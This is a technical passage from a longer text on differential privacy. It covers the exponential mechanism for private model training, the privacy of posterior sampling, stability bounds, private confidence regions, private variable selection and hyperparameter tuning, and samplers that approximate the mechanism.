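The same theorem gives a guarantee for an ordinary Bayesian posterior, with no k to choose. In logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a normal prior with standard deviation σ on each coefficient, the exponent is the sum of the losses plus ‖h‖²/(2σ²), so it is 1/σ²-strongly convex. Replacing a record changes it by a function with slope at most 2, so one draw from the posterior is 2σ-Gaussian private, whatever the number of records. Setting σ = 0.25 gives μ = 0.5, but that is a strong prior, which keeps most coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5.

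This does not work for linear regression on an unbounded space, because the slope of the squared error has no upper limit. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, instead start from an exact formula for the Rényi divergences, which measure how much two neighbouring posteriors differ and can be converted into approximate-privacy guarantees. Each divergence depends only on two exponential averages of the log-likelihood ratio between the datasets. Bounding those averages gives a guarantee when the ratio is bounded, has tails like a normal variable, or has heavier, exponential tails. Their applications include linear regression with normal priors on the coefficients.

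### Stability that improves with more data

For new data, privacy alone gives a stability bound of e^ε − 1, which does not shrink as the dataset grows. Strong convexity gives a bound that does. Suppose every record's loss is λ-strongly convex, and the difference between any two records' losses is G-Lipschitz. Gopi and colleagues proved that, for any k, a draw from exp(−kF) has an expected excess population risk of at most

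G²/(λn) + d/k.

The first term is the stability bound, and the second is the excess on the dataset. The proof of the stability bound uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution moves when one record is replaced. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other, over all ways of pairing the draws.

The privacy theorem limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions to its value for two normal distributions, μ²/2 = kG²/(2λn²). Talagrand's inequality converts this into a distance. For a distribution whose exponent is kλ-strongly convex, the Wasserstein distance is at most

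√(2·KL/(kλ)) = G/(λn).

The multiplier k cancels. The same bound holds for how far the exact minimiser moves when one record changes, so drawing the model at random makes it no less stable. The replacement argument from the section on new data compares the loss on a record under two neighbouring datasets. Only differences between records' losses matter, because any part of the loss shared by all records has the same average under both datasets. These differences have slope at most G, so the gap between empirical and population risk is at most G·G/(λn).

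For a convex loss, the owner adds the penalty and pays its bias as well. With k = μ²λn²/G², the three terms add up to

(G²/λ)·(1/n + d/(μ²n²)) + λD²/2,

and the best λ gives a total of GD√(2/n + 2d/(μ²n²)). In the example with 100 coefficients and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.0144 at μ = 0.5 and 0.0141 with no privacy at all. Nearly all of it comes from sampling error. The best λ is also 0.0144, about five times the value that was best for the empirical risk.

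Previously, no single private algorithm was known to reach the best rates on both the dataset and new data unless the loss was smooth. The penalised exponential mechanism also allows losses with corners. Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay obtained comparable results at the same time by studying Langevin diffusion, a continuous-time version of noisy gradient descent whose long-run distribution is proportional to exp(−kF). Their results cover both pure and approximate privacy.

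### How far the coefficients are from the truth

A hospital may care about the coefficients themselves, for example to judge whether a blood marker really predicts response. Risk bounds do not answer that. Chen, Cho and Awan (2026), in *Private Confidence Regions for M-Estimation via Exponential Mechanism Asymptotics*, worked out the distribution of the error when the number of coefficients is fixed and the number of records grows. Let h₀ be the model with the lowest population risk, ĥ the one with the lowest empirical risk, and h_λ the minimiser of the penalised risk. The released model h then has the error

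h − h₀ = (ĥ − h₀) + (h_λ − ĥ) + (h − h_λ),

which is sampling error plus bias from the penalty plus noise from the mechanism.

When k is large, the mechanism draws models close to h_λ, where F looks like a quadratic. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the population risk at h₀, which Chen and colleagues assume is positive definite. The noise is then approximately normal, with covariance

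H⁻¹/k = (G²/(μ²λn²))·H⁻¹.

If the loss is strongly convex, then λ is fixed and there is no added penalty, so the noise is of order 1/(μn). The sampling error is of order 1/√n, so the noise becomes negligible beside it as n grows. Under the usual calibration, by contrast, k grows only like n, so the noise remains comparable to the sampling error however large n is.

If the loss is only convex, the owner adds a penalty whose weight λ shrinks as n grows. The bias is then approximately −λH⁻¹h₀, and the noise is of order 1/(μn√λ). Their ratio is of order κ = μnλ^(3/2), which determines the shape of the total error around ĥ:

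- If κ goes to zero, the noise dominates and the error is normal with mean zero.
- If κ approaches a positive constant, the error is normal but its centre is shifted by the bias.
- If κ grows without limit, the bias dominates, and the error divided by λ approaches the fixed vector −H⁻¹h₀.

Noise and bias balance at λ = (μn)^(−2/3), where both are of order (μn)^(−2/3). For a fixed μ, this is smaller than the sampling error once n is large. The λ that minimises the bound on empirical risk is of order 1/n, which leaves noise of order 1/√n. The λ that minimises the bound on population risk is of order 1/√n, which leaves a bias of the same order. Neither error becomes negligible next to the sampling error, so an owner who wants accurate coefficients should choose a λ between these two.

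Since the leading part of the bias is known, Chen and colleagues can correct it by releasing h + λH⁻¹h instead of h. They also prove that the sampling error and the noise become independent as n grows, so their covariances add. Independence needs a proof because both errors depend on the same data. For example, if the two errors were Z and −Z for a normal variable Z, each would be normal, but their sum would always be zero.

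The resulting 95% confidence region is an ellipsoid around the corrected model. Its shape depends on H and on the variability of the loss gradients. Both must also be estimated privately, so the method makes three releases, each at μ/√3.

### Coverage in simulations

Chen and colleagues tested the regions on simulated logistic regressions with six coefficients at a total of μ = 0.6, repeating each setting 1,000 times. The theory assumes exact draws from the density, but they drew each model with a random walk of 2,000 steps, which only approximates it. The table gives the share of regions that contained the true coefficients, with the effective diameter of the regions in brackets. The target share is 95%, and the allowed coefficients fill a ball of diameter 4.

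| Records | Exponential mechanism | Same, ignoring its noise | Noisy gradient descent | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% (3.42) | 0.7% (0.94) | 65.5% (1.15) | 100% (3.93) |
| 3,200 | 95.0% (1.68) | 1.2% (0.48) | 84.2% (0.51) | 96.0% (2.17) |
| 12,800 | 94.2% (0.74) | 3.5% (0.24) | 92.9% (0.25) | 93.5% (0.65) |

Objective perturbation used ε = 0.4807 under pure privacy, which implies μ = 0.6. The exponential mechanism's regions reached the target coverage sooner than those for noisy gradient descent, but partly because they were very wide. With 200 records they filled the whole ball of allowed coefficients, so their 100% coverage was uninformative. With 12,800 records, the regions for noisy gradient descent were a third as wide as the exponential mechanism's, and their coverage was only two percentage points below the target.

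The third column shows how slowly the noise shrinks relative to the sampling error. In this design G² is 24 and the draw itself uses μ = 0.346, so the variance of the noise is 200/n^(1/3) times that of the sampling error. The ratio is still about 8.5 at 12,800 records and would reach 1 only at eight million.

The differences were clearer with more coefficients. With 42 coefficients and 32,000 records, the exponential mechanism's regions contained the true values 94.9% of the time, compared with 87.0% for objective perturbation. With 8,000 records or fewer, the exponential mechanism's regions again filled the whole ball.

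The method did best on a strongly convex problem with real data. Chen and colleagues used 20,640 records from a California housing dataset to predict house values from four features, including median income and latitude. They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, with a fixed ridge penalty of weight 0.1. They drew smaller samples from the dataset and treated the fit on all the records as the truth. For samples of 400 to 12,800 records, the method's coverage was between 94.4% and 95.9%, against 88.6% to 92.3% for noisy gradient descent. Its regions were also about 15% narrower for samples of up to 6,400 records.

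The second derivative of the Huber loss jumps where the quadratic part meets the linear part. This breaks one of the theory's smoothness conditions, yet coverage did not get worse. However, the target in this test was the penalised fit. A fixed penalty of 0.1 pulls the coefficients towards zero, and these regions do not correct for that, so they give little information about the coefficients of an unpenalised regression.

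## Choosing the model's size and the penalty's weight privately

So far the owner has fixed the set of allowed models and the penalty before looking at the data. In practice, analysts want to use the data to choose the number of variables in the model and the strength of the penalty. Either choice can leak information about a single record, so it must use part of the privacy budget or part of the data.

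### Sparse regression in two stages

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and wants to predict response to a drug from five of 20,000 genes. Drawing all 20,000 coefficients at once is hopeless. For a convex loss in [0, 1] at ε = 1, the bound d/k on the expected excess is 4, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues apply the exponential mechanism twice instead, in their Example 22:

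1. Score each set of s variables by minus the lowest penalised risk of any model that uses only those variables. Draw one set at privacy level ε₁.
2. Draw the s coefficients with density proportional to exp(−kF(h, Z)), at privacy level ε₂.

The score of a set has the same low sensitivity as the risk of a single model. If h is the lowest-risk model in a set for the dataset Z, its risk on a neighbour Z′ is at most Δ higher, so the lowest risk in that set rises by at most Δ. The same holds with Z and Z′ swapped. The second draw is ε₂-private whichever set is drawn first, so by composition the two draws together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-private.

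The first draw adds at most s·ln d/k₁ to the expected risk, because there are fewer than d^s sets to choose from. The second adds at most a further s/k₂ if the loss is convex.

The hospital has 2.7 × 10¹⁹ sets of genes to choose from, a number whose natural logarithm is 44.7. If it splits ε = 1 evenly, both multipliers are 2,500. The choice of genes then adds at most 0.018 to the expected risk, and the draw of coefficients adds 0.002. Doubling the number of candidate genes would add only 0.0014. Since most of the added risk comes from choosing the genes, the hospital can cut the total from 0.020 to 0.016 by using three quarters of ε for that step.

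Wang and colleagues use their volume condition A2 instead of assuming convexity. For the choice of variables, K = d^s and ρ = 0. Within the chosen set of variables, good models fill a share of about (t/L)^s, so ρ = s. The example gives ρ = 0 for both stages, but its error bound includes the s·log n term that ρ = s produces, so its conclusion still holds.

The first stage requires computing the best fit on every set, which would take the hospital about 845,000 years at a million fits per second. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general even without privacy, so faster methods have to rely on assumptions about the data.

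One such method, from Kifer and colleagues, splits the records into √n blocks, runs an ordinary sparse regression on each to select its s most important variables, and counts how many blocks select each variable. It adds noise to these counts and keeps the s variables with the highest noisy counts. One patient can change only one block's selections. If every block finds the right variables, the private method also finds them, except with probability at most d·exp(−ε√n/(8s)), where the noisy counting uses half of ε. For five genes out of 20,000 at ε = 1, this bound exceeds 1 at 10,000 patients, so it guarantees nothing. At 250,000 patients the failure probability is at most 7.5%, and at a million it is negligible. But each block then has only 500 or 1,000 patients, respectively, from which to find the right five genes.

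The algorithms in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* (Smith and Thakurta, 2012) also rely on agreement. They return exactly what an ordinary selection method would choose whenever small changes to the dataset would not alter that choice.

### Penalising the number of variables

The two-stage method needs s in advance. If we instead penalise each variable, we can choose s from the data, as in the classical criteria AIC and BIC, which add a fixed penalty per variable to a measure of misfit. *Differentially private model selection with penalized and constrained likelihood* (Lei, Charest and colleagues, 2018) made this approach private for linear regression.

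To bound the squared error, they scale every predictor to lie between −1 and 1, assume outcomes lie between −r and r, and allow only coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most R. Predictions then lie between −R and R, so one record contributes at most (r + R)² to the sum of squared errors. For each candidate set of variables, the algorithm finds the smallest sum of squared errors under this constraint and adds a penalty for each variable. It then either adds Laplace noise to the totals and picks the lowest, or samples a set with the exponential mechanism.

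A second algorithm handles outcomes with unknown variance. Its score is the logarithm of the squared error, which one record can change a lot if the fit is nearly perfect. Lei and colleagues therefore use part of the privacy budget to compute a noisy lower bound on the squared error, and scale the remaining noise to it. The bound has a small probability of being wrong, so this version gives approximate differential privacy.

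The usual penalty per variable is too small here. If outcomes have unit variance, r = 4, R = 2 and ε = 1, the noise on each total has scale 2 × 36 = 72. At 1,000 records, BIC's penalty is only 6.9 per variable, so noise decides whether a useless variable is included. A useful variable with coefficient 1 and values spread evenly between −1 and 1 lowers the squared error by about 333 at 1,000 records but only about 33 at 100. Raising R to 8 would quadruple the noise scale to 288, making the variable hard to detect even at 1,000 records.

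In simulations with six candidate variables, the private method failed when R was far below the sum of the true coefficients' absolute values, and it lost some accuracy when R was too large. In the larger samples, it found the right model over a wide range of settings. On a small prostate cancer dataset with five predictors and 32 possible models, ordinary selection chose cancer volume and prostate weight. The private method's success rate fell quickly as ε decreased. On hundreds of thousands of house sales around San Francisco, it chose the same model as ordinary selection for suitable settings.

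These tests measured accuracy without a complete privacy guarantee, because r was the largest outcome in the data, which can be one person's value. Lei and colleagues prove that the method finds the right model as the dataset grows, under conditions close to those needed without privacy. They leave open how to choose R and the penalty per variable privately.

### Why a tuned weight breaks the proof

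The same difficulty arises with any penalty weight the owner picks by looking at the records. Replacing one record can change the weight, and the penalty then no longer cancels in the privacy proof.

Suppose an owner with 1,000 records and ε = 1 tries ridge weights of 0.01 and 0.1 and keeps the one whose model makes fewer mistakes. If the two are nearly tied, replacing one record can switch the choice from 0.01 to 0.1. The penalty on a model of length 5 then rises from 0.125 to 1.25. With k = 500, this lowers the model's probability density relative to the zero model's by a factor of e⁵⁶², while pure privacy at ε = 1 allows that ratio to change by a factor of at most e². An attacker can often tell from the length of the released coefficient vector which ridge weight the owner used, and so learn about the record that decided the choice.

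Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest two solutions. If a public sample from the same population exists, the owner can tune on that and use the result on the private records at no privacy cost. Otherwise, the owner can tune on separate parts of the private data:

1. List m candidate weights without looking at the data, and split the records into m + 1 equal parts.
2. Train one ε-private model on each of the first m parts, each with a different weight.
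3. Count the mistakes zᵢ that each model makes on the last part, and release model i with probability proportional to exp(−εzᵢ/2).

The whole procedure is ε-private because each record is in only one part. If the replaced record is in a training part, it affects only the model trained on that part, whose output probabilities change by a factor of at most e^ε, and the final choice depends on the record only through that model. If the record is in the last part, the models stay the same and the exponential mechanism makes the choice ε-private.

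The final choice adds little error. With five weights and ε = 0.05, the bound for finite lists implies with 95% confidence that the released model makes at most 184 more mistakes on the last part of the data than the best of the five, or 0.7% of a validation set of 25,000.

The main drawback is that each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Tuning eight weights on the census income data would leave about 5,000 of the 45,220 records for each model. At ε = 0.1, the privacy noise would be as large as that from training on all the records at ε = 0.011. Chaudhuri and colleagues judged that dataset too small for private tuning and tested the procedure only on the network data. They trained a model for each of five weights, using between 60,000 and 120,000 records per model, at ε = 0.01 and 0.05. Objective perturbation did better than output perturbation throughout. The private models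 usually improved with more data, while the ordinary ones had already levelled off.

### From a good average to a reliable result

Theorem 25 of Wang and colleagues uses the same technique for a different purpose. Their accuracy results bound the expected excess population risk by some ξ(n), but an owner trains only once, and that run may do worse than average. Markov's inequality alone guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 20·ξ(n) with 95% probability, or 1,000·ξ(n) with 99.9% probability.

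To do better, the owner splits the records into a + 1 parts and runs the same private learner, with the same settings, on each of the first a parts. Each run has an excess risk of at most e·ξ(n/(a + 1)) with probability at least 1 − 1/e. The probability that every run exceeds this bound is at most e^(−a), so a only has to grow like ln(3/β) for a failure probability of β. The exponential mechanism then picks one of these models by its loss on the last part.

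Five runs, each on a sixth of the data, are enough for 95% confidence, and 99.9% confidence takes nine runs. If ξ(n) shrinks like 1/√n, the main term is 6.7·ξ(n) instead of 20·ξ(n) at 95% confidence, and 8.6·ξ(n) instead of 1,000·ξ(n) at 99.9%.

The theorem's statement contains two slips that don't affect the main idea. Its privacy level has ln(3/n) where the proof requires ln(3/β); the printed expression would give parts of negative size for any realistic n. The statement also gives the extra error from validation and selection as order √(ln(3/β)/n), but the proof yields ln(3/β)/√n.

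### Tuning on all the records

Splitting the records saves computing time and keeps the validation records separate, but it does not reduce the noise needed for privacy, because a model trained on a sixth of the records at privacy level ε has the same nε as one trained on all of them at ε/6. Later methods do better because only the model they release counts towards the privacy loss.

Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, trace the idea to Liu and Talwar, who showed in 2019 that an owner can run an ε-private learner a random number of times and release the best result with a total privacy loss of 3ε. Liu and Talwar also proved that no useful general-purpose method can have a privacy loss much below 2ε, and Papernot and Steinke came arbitrarily close to that limit in 2022. These methods require every candidate to have the same ε.

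Ghazi and colleagues removed that restriction. Candidate i is any εᵢ-private learner whose output includes a score, and ε′ is a small extra budget:

1. Draw a random whole number J ≥ 0 with probability proportional to e^(−ε′J).
2. Run each candidate i with probability e^(−εᵢJ), and skip it otherwise.
3. Release the output with the best score, or nothing if no candidate ran.

If the released output comes from candidate i, the privacy loss is only 2εᵢ + ε′, even if candidates with a much larger ε also ran. The proof compares a run on Z that drew J with a run on Z′ that drew J + 1. The probability of the draw changes by a factor of e^(ε′), the chance that candidate i runs by e^(εᵢ), and the density of its output by at most another e^(εᵢ). Another candidate j can be up to e^(εⱼ) times as likely to produce a better score on Z′, but its chance of running is lower by the same factor, so it is no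 more likely to beat candidate i and adds nothing to the privacy loss.

If the score comes from a validation set with sensitive records, the owner must also make it private by adding noise, and include the resulting privacy loss in the total.

This method requires extra computing time rather than extra data. With εᵢ = ε′ = 1/3, the total ε is 1. If some candidate reaches a given score in at least half of its runs, the guarantee requires the owner to list every candidate 296 times to reach that score with 95% probability. About 172 of these run on average. The table compares the methods at a total ε of 1 with 10,000 records. It gives each candidate's nε, which determines the size of the privacy noise, and ignores the ε used for private scores in the second row.

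| Method | nε per candidate, 5 weights | nε per candidate, 20 weights | Average training runs, 5 and 20 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 1,667 | 476 | 5 and 20 |
| Random skipping | 3,333 | 3,333 | 860 and 3,450 |

The known guarantees are weaker for learners with Gaussian or approximate privacy, such as the exponential mechanism with a quadratic penalty and a larger k. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses Papernot and Steinke's method to tune a margin parameter. Under its theorem, with a total ε of 1, 10,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, each run can have a Gaussian privacy parameter of about 0.020 for five candidates and 0.019 for 1,000. The number of candidates hardly matters, but each run is very noisy.

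A grid soon becomes too large to search when there are several parameters to tune. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) instead privately estimates which small change to the current settings would reduce the validation error, and moves in that direction. The method finds a local optimum, and in tests with many parameters it beat even non-private random search.

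An owner can also avoid tuning. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) does this for the step size in private gradient descent. For the penalty weight, the owner can use the formula λ ≈ √(d/(nε)), which worked nearly as well as tuning in the warfarin regressions.

### Drawing the weight together with the model

For the exponential mechanism, there is a cheaper way to tune, because its penalty is a prior. The owner lists m weights and turns each one into a normalised prior π_λ(h), proportional to exp(−kλ‖h‖²/2). The mechanism then draws a weight and a model together, with density proportional to

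π_λ(h) · exp(−k·R̂(h, Z)).

The list and the priors do not depend on the data, and the score is still minus the empirical risk, so the joint draw is ε-private with the usual k. In Bayesian terms, this is a hierarchical prior. The lower bound of 2ε does not apply, because it concerns methods that must work with any private learner.

Let p_λ be the distribution that the mechanism would use with λ fixed. By the free-energy property, the expected empirical risk of the joint draw is at most

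min over λ of { E_{p_λ}[R̂] + (1/k)·KL(p_λ‖π_λ) } + (ln m)/k.

The last term accounts for not knowing the best weight. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, it is 0.0003 for five candidate weights and 0.0014 for 1,000.

The method favours weights whose prior puts enough probability on models that fit well, which may differ from the weight with the lowest validation error. It also needs the same k for every weight, which rules out the calibration k = μ²λn²/G² from the previous section, where the weight sets the privacy level. A mixture of normal priors with different widths is not log-concave, so sampling is harder even when the loss is convex.

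## Drawing the sample in practice

The last step of the recipe is to draw a model with density proportional to exp(−kF(h, Z)). For a short list of models, a computer can calculate every weight, add them up and pick a model with probability proportional to its weight. For a vector of coefficients, the normalising constant C(Z) rarely has a formula. A fine grid works for the clinic example, which has only two coordinates. For LORIS, which has 22 coefficients, a grid with ten points per coefficient would need 10²² points.

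Rejection sampling avoids computing the normalising constant. It draws a model from the base measure, keeps it with probability exp(−k(F − F*)), and otherwise tries again. The model it keeps has exactly the right distribution, but finding one can take too many draws to be practical. In the earlier example of 10,000 identical records in ten dimensions, with distance as the loss and k = 5,000, the method keeps only about one draw in 3 × 10²⁷ if the records sit at the centre of a ball of diameter 1.

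Most samplers are random walks instead. From the current model h, a walk proposes a nearby model h′ and moves there with probability min(1, exp(−k(F(h′) − F(h)))), otherwise staying at h. This probability depends only on the difference between the two risks, because C(Z) cancels. In the long run the walk visits each region in the right proportion, but after finitely many steps its distribution is only close to the target. The privacy proof covers an exact draw, so it does not directly apply to this approximate one.

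### How sampling error weakens the guarantee

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set. Suppose that for every dataset the sampler's distribution P̃ is within η of the exact distribution P, and that the exact draw is ε-private. Then for neighbours Z and Z′ and any set S,

P̃_Z(S) ≤ P_Z(S) + η ≤ e^ε·P_Z′(S) + η ≤ e^ε·P̃_Z′(S) + (1 + e^ε)·η.

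The sampler therefore satisfies approximate privacy with δ = (1 + e^ε)η. At ε = 1, keeping δ below 10⁻⁶ requires η below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the exact draw has its own δ, the two values add. Accuracy changes little, since an error of η changes the expected value of a loss in [0, 1] by at most η.

A bound on total variation distance, however small, does not guarantee pure privacy. Suppose a walk starts at the exact minimiser and rejects each proposal with probability 1/2. With probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it has not moved after 1,000 steps and releases the minimiser. Under a neighbouring dataset with a different minimiser, the probability of releasing that exact vector is zero. This violates pure privacy, even though the event is too unlikely to occur in practice.

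Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, give an example without a data-dependent starting point. Moving 1% of the probability of the uniform distribution on [0, 1] into an interval of length 0.01·e⁻¹⁰⁰ changes the distribution by only about 0.01 in total variation distance, but it makes the density inside that interval e¹⁰⁰ times too high.

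Pure privacy requires the ratio of the sampler's density to the exact mechanism's density to be close to 1 at every point. The infinity distance between the two densities is the largest absolute value of the logarithm of this ratio. If it is at most η, the sampler is (ε + 2η)-private, because the error enters once for Z and once for Z′.

### A walk on a grid

Bassily and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time sampler with this stronger guarantee for general convex Lipschitz losses. It builds on a grid walk that Applegate and Kannan published in 1991:

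1. Enclose the region of allowed models in a cube, and extend the loss to the whole cube without making it steeper.
2. Add a term that is zero inside the region and grows outside it, so that the walk ends inside with probability at least 1/2.
3. Divide the cube into small cells and walk at random between neighbouring cells, favouring those with higher weights.
4. Pick a uniformly random point in the final cell and release it if it lies in the region. Otherwise start again, and after too many failures release a random point from a fixed ball inside the region.

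The grid makes a pointwise guarantee possible. It has finitely many cells, each with positive probability, so after enough steps the walk's probability for every cell is within a small factor of the correct value. The density must barely change within a cell, so the cell width must be proportional to the error allowed. The number of steps grows with the inverse square of that width. The algorithm also uses a third of the usual exponent, which leaves two thirds of ε for the sampler's error and triples the bound on the excess risk.

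The running time is of order D²d³n³·max(d·log(Ddn), εDn) when L = 1 and the region is well-rounded. With d = 10 coefficients, n = 10,000 records, D = 2 and ε = 1, that is about 8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 2,500 years at a billion steps a second. This is an upper bound, so a real walk may converge much sooner, but nobody could certify that it had converged.

### Smoothing out the error

Mangoubi and Vishnoi do without the grid. They take a sample from any walk with a total variation guarantee and repair it:

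1. Add a random vector drawn uniformly from a tiny ball.
2. Stretch the result slightly away from the centre of the region, so that points near the boundary get their fair share of probability.
3. If the result lies in the region, release it with probability 1/2. Otherwise go back to the start with a new sample.

The random vector spreads any spike over a ball, so the density at a point depends on the probability that the walk ends in the small ball around it. A total variation error of η changes that probability by at most η, which is negligible if η is far smaller than the probability. But in high dimensions a tiny ball far from the minimum has almost no probability, so for ten coefficients in a ball, 10,000 records and ε = 1, η has to be below about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰.

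Such an error is feasible because the best walks reduce it exponentially fast. A walk that halves its error every fixed number of steps needs about 3,650 halvings here, compared with 22 for η = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. However, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds after about 16 digits, so a guarantee this fine applies to an idealised computer.

For regions with flat faces, Mangoubi and Vishnoi combine the repair with the Dikin walk, which adapts the shape of its steps to the distances to the faces. With ten coefficients in a box, 10,000 records and ε = 1, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ evaluations of the full risk, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improved walk in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions over Polytopes via a Soft-Threshold Dikin Walk* (2022) reduces the bound by a further factor of about d⁴ when the region has about as many faces as dimensions.

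### Hiding the error with noise

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy*, correct the sample by treating its error as private information that must be hidden. They measure this error by the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the smallest Δ for which each draw of the walk can be paired with an exact draw at most Δ away.

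The walk's output is then an exact draw, which is already private, plus an error of length at most Δ. Replacing one record can change that error by at most 2Δ. If length is measured by summing the absolute values of the coefficients, adding Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε′ to every coefficient makes the output (ε + ε′)-private. If the exact draw is μ-Gaussian private, adding normal noise with standard deviation 2Δ/μ′ instead makes the output √(μ² + μ′²)-Gaussian private. Neither guarantee has a δ. The owner can make Δ a millionth or less, so the noise barely affects accuracy.

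A total variation bound implies a bound on this distance if the walk stays in a ball and the target density has a positive minimum there. In ordinary distance, it is enough that η is below half of that minimum times the volume of a ball of diameter Δ. This threshold is again exponentially small, so Lin and colleagues use a walk that converges exponentially fast. Each step moves downhill along the gradient, adds normal noise, and accepts or rejects the move so that the walk's long-run distribution is exactly the target. If the walk leaves the ball, the algorithm discards its endpoint and restarts.

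Their full method first uses output perturbation to find a small ball, as Bassily and colleagues do in their localisation step, and then runs a random walk inside it. The whole procedure is 3ε-private. For smooth and strongly convex losses, its running time grows almost linearly with the number of records n, whereas the earlier pure-privacy sampler took time of order n⁴.

Plain output perturbation already does well on such losses, and the gain over it depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The excess risk bound for output perturbation is proportional to κ, while Lin and colleagues' bound grows only with ln κ. At κ = 100 these factors are 100 and 4.6, before constants. Lin and colleagues leave open the best possible running time for the losses with corners on which the exponential mechanism has its clearest advantage.

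### Two easy draws in alternation

Under approximate or Gaussian privacy a total variation guarantee is enough, and much faster samplers exist. The sampler in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* builds on a method by Lee, Shen and Tian that alternates between two draws. It adds a second vector y to the model h and samples both from the density proportional to

exp(−kF(h, Z) − ‖h − y‖²/(2s²)).

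Integrating out y leaves exp(−kF), so a sampler for the pair also samples h correctly. Each round has two steps:

1. Given h, draw y from a normal distribution centred on h with variance s² in each direction.
2. Given y, draw a new h from the density above.

The first step is trivial. The second is easy if s is small, because the quadratic term then dominates and the density is almost normal. The sampler proposes a model from a suitable normal distribution and accepts or rejects it.

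An exact acceptance test can use random records instead of computing the risk on all n. The test must accept with a probability proportional to e^w, where computing w takes a full pass over the data. One random record gives an estimate W whose average is w, but using e^W in place of e^w gives the wrong answer. For example, if W is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then w = 0 and the right acceptance probability, scaled so that it never exceeds 1, is e^(w−1) = 0.37. Using e^(W−1) instead gives 0.57 on average.

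Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy log-concave sampling with stochastic queries*, explain a way round this for estimates between −1 and 1. Draw a random whole number J from a Poisson distribution with mean 2, take J fresh estimates, and accept with probability

((1 + W₁)/2) · … · ((1 + W_J)/2).

For a fixed J, the average of this product is ((1 + w)/2)^J. Averaging over J then gives exactly e^(w−1). In the example, the test accepts only if all J estimates are +1, which happens 37% of the time. Gopi and colleagues' sampler also uses unbiased estimates, each based on one record's loss.

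The estimates stay in a fixed range only if s is small enough. A Lipschitz function of a normal vector varies by about its slope times s, whatever the dimension, so s must be about 1/(kL). The quadratic penalty makes the exponent kλ-strongly convex, so the error shrinks appreciably after about 1/(s²kλ) rounds. Sampling therefore takes on the order of kL²/λ evaluations of one record's loss, times a squared logarithm. With the calibration k = μ²λn²/G² from the section on quadratic penalties, kL²/λ equals μ²n²L²/G², so the dimension and the penalty weight affect the total only through the logarithm.

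The table compares this count with the two best earlier counts that Gopi and colleagues list for losses with corners, at a constant ε and 10,000 records. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Sampler | Order of cost | 10 coefficients | 100 coefficients | 1,000 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient walk (Langevin) | n⁴d gradients | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Earlier walk using loss values | nd³ loss values | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
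| Alternating sampler | n² loss values | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

The first row comes from *Faster Differentially Private Samplers via Rényi Divergence Analysis of Discretized Langevin MCMC* (2020). Its guarantee is in Rényi divergence, which is stricter than total variation but not enough for pure privacy. The alternating sampler beats the second row only when d is larger than the cube root of n, which is about 22 for 10,000 records. Computing a hundred million loss values takes 10,000 passes over those records. With the logarithm included, this is feasible but slow for a linear model.

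If the data owner cares only about performance on new data, fewer loss evaluations are enough, on the order of n·min(n, d). Gopi and colleagues prove that no algorithm using loss values can achieve the best excess population risk with substantially fewer.

Sampling takes much less computation when the loss is smooth. Lee, Shen and Tian's method needs about n + κ(√(nd) + d) gradients of single records. For logistic regression with 100 coefficients, 10,000 records, D = 1 and μ = 0.5, the best penalty gives κ of about 45, so the method needs roughly 60,000 gradients, or six passes over the data, again before constants and logarithms. Chen, Chewi and colleagues remove the separate d term from this count, which helps only when there are more coefficients than records. With 1,000 patients and 20,000 genes, this reduces the factor multiplying κ from about 24,500 to 4,500.

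### Noisy gradients and heavy tails

The main result of Chen, Chewi and colleagues concerns samplers that see only noisy gradients, such as the gradient on one random record. They prove that if large errors in the gradient are exponentially rare, the number of queries needed to sample to accuracy η grows only as a power of log(1/η). By contrast, finding the minimum of a function to within η takes a number of noisy gradients proportional to 1/η, even when the function is strongly convex.

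The difference between 1/η and log(1/η) matters for privacy because η has to be so small. At η = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, 1/η is 3.7 million, while log(1/η) is 15. Losses with bounded slopes meet the condition because no single record's gradient can be far from the average.

If only the variance of the gradients is bounded, the smallest possible number of gradient queries is proportional to 1/η. Two targets can differ by a tiny shift while their noisy gradients agree except for rare, large corrections. A sampler that encounters no correction cannot distinguish the targets, and a variance bound allows corrections so rare that the sampler needs about 1/η queries to encounter one often enough. Squared error with unbounded features can behave this way, so a data owner may have to bound the features for the sampler as well as for the privacy proof.

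When the models must stay in a bounded region, the second draw of each round is from a normal distribution cut off at the boundary. The simplest approach is to draw from the uncut normal until a point lands inside, which can take very long if y is far outside. Dang and Liang (2025), in *Oracle-based Uniform Sampling from Convex Bodies*, centre the proposals on the point of the region nearest to y and then correct for the shift. Their theory covers a constant loss. With a suitable step size and a starting distribution already equal to the target, the method averages about five proposals per round, and no output falls outside the region.

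### When the loss is not convex

For a neural network, exp(−kF) can have many separate peaks. An exact draw would still be private, but no known sampler is proven to get close to the target distribution in reasonable time for networks in general.

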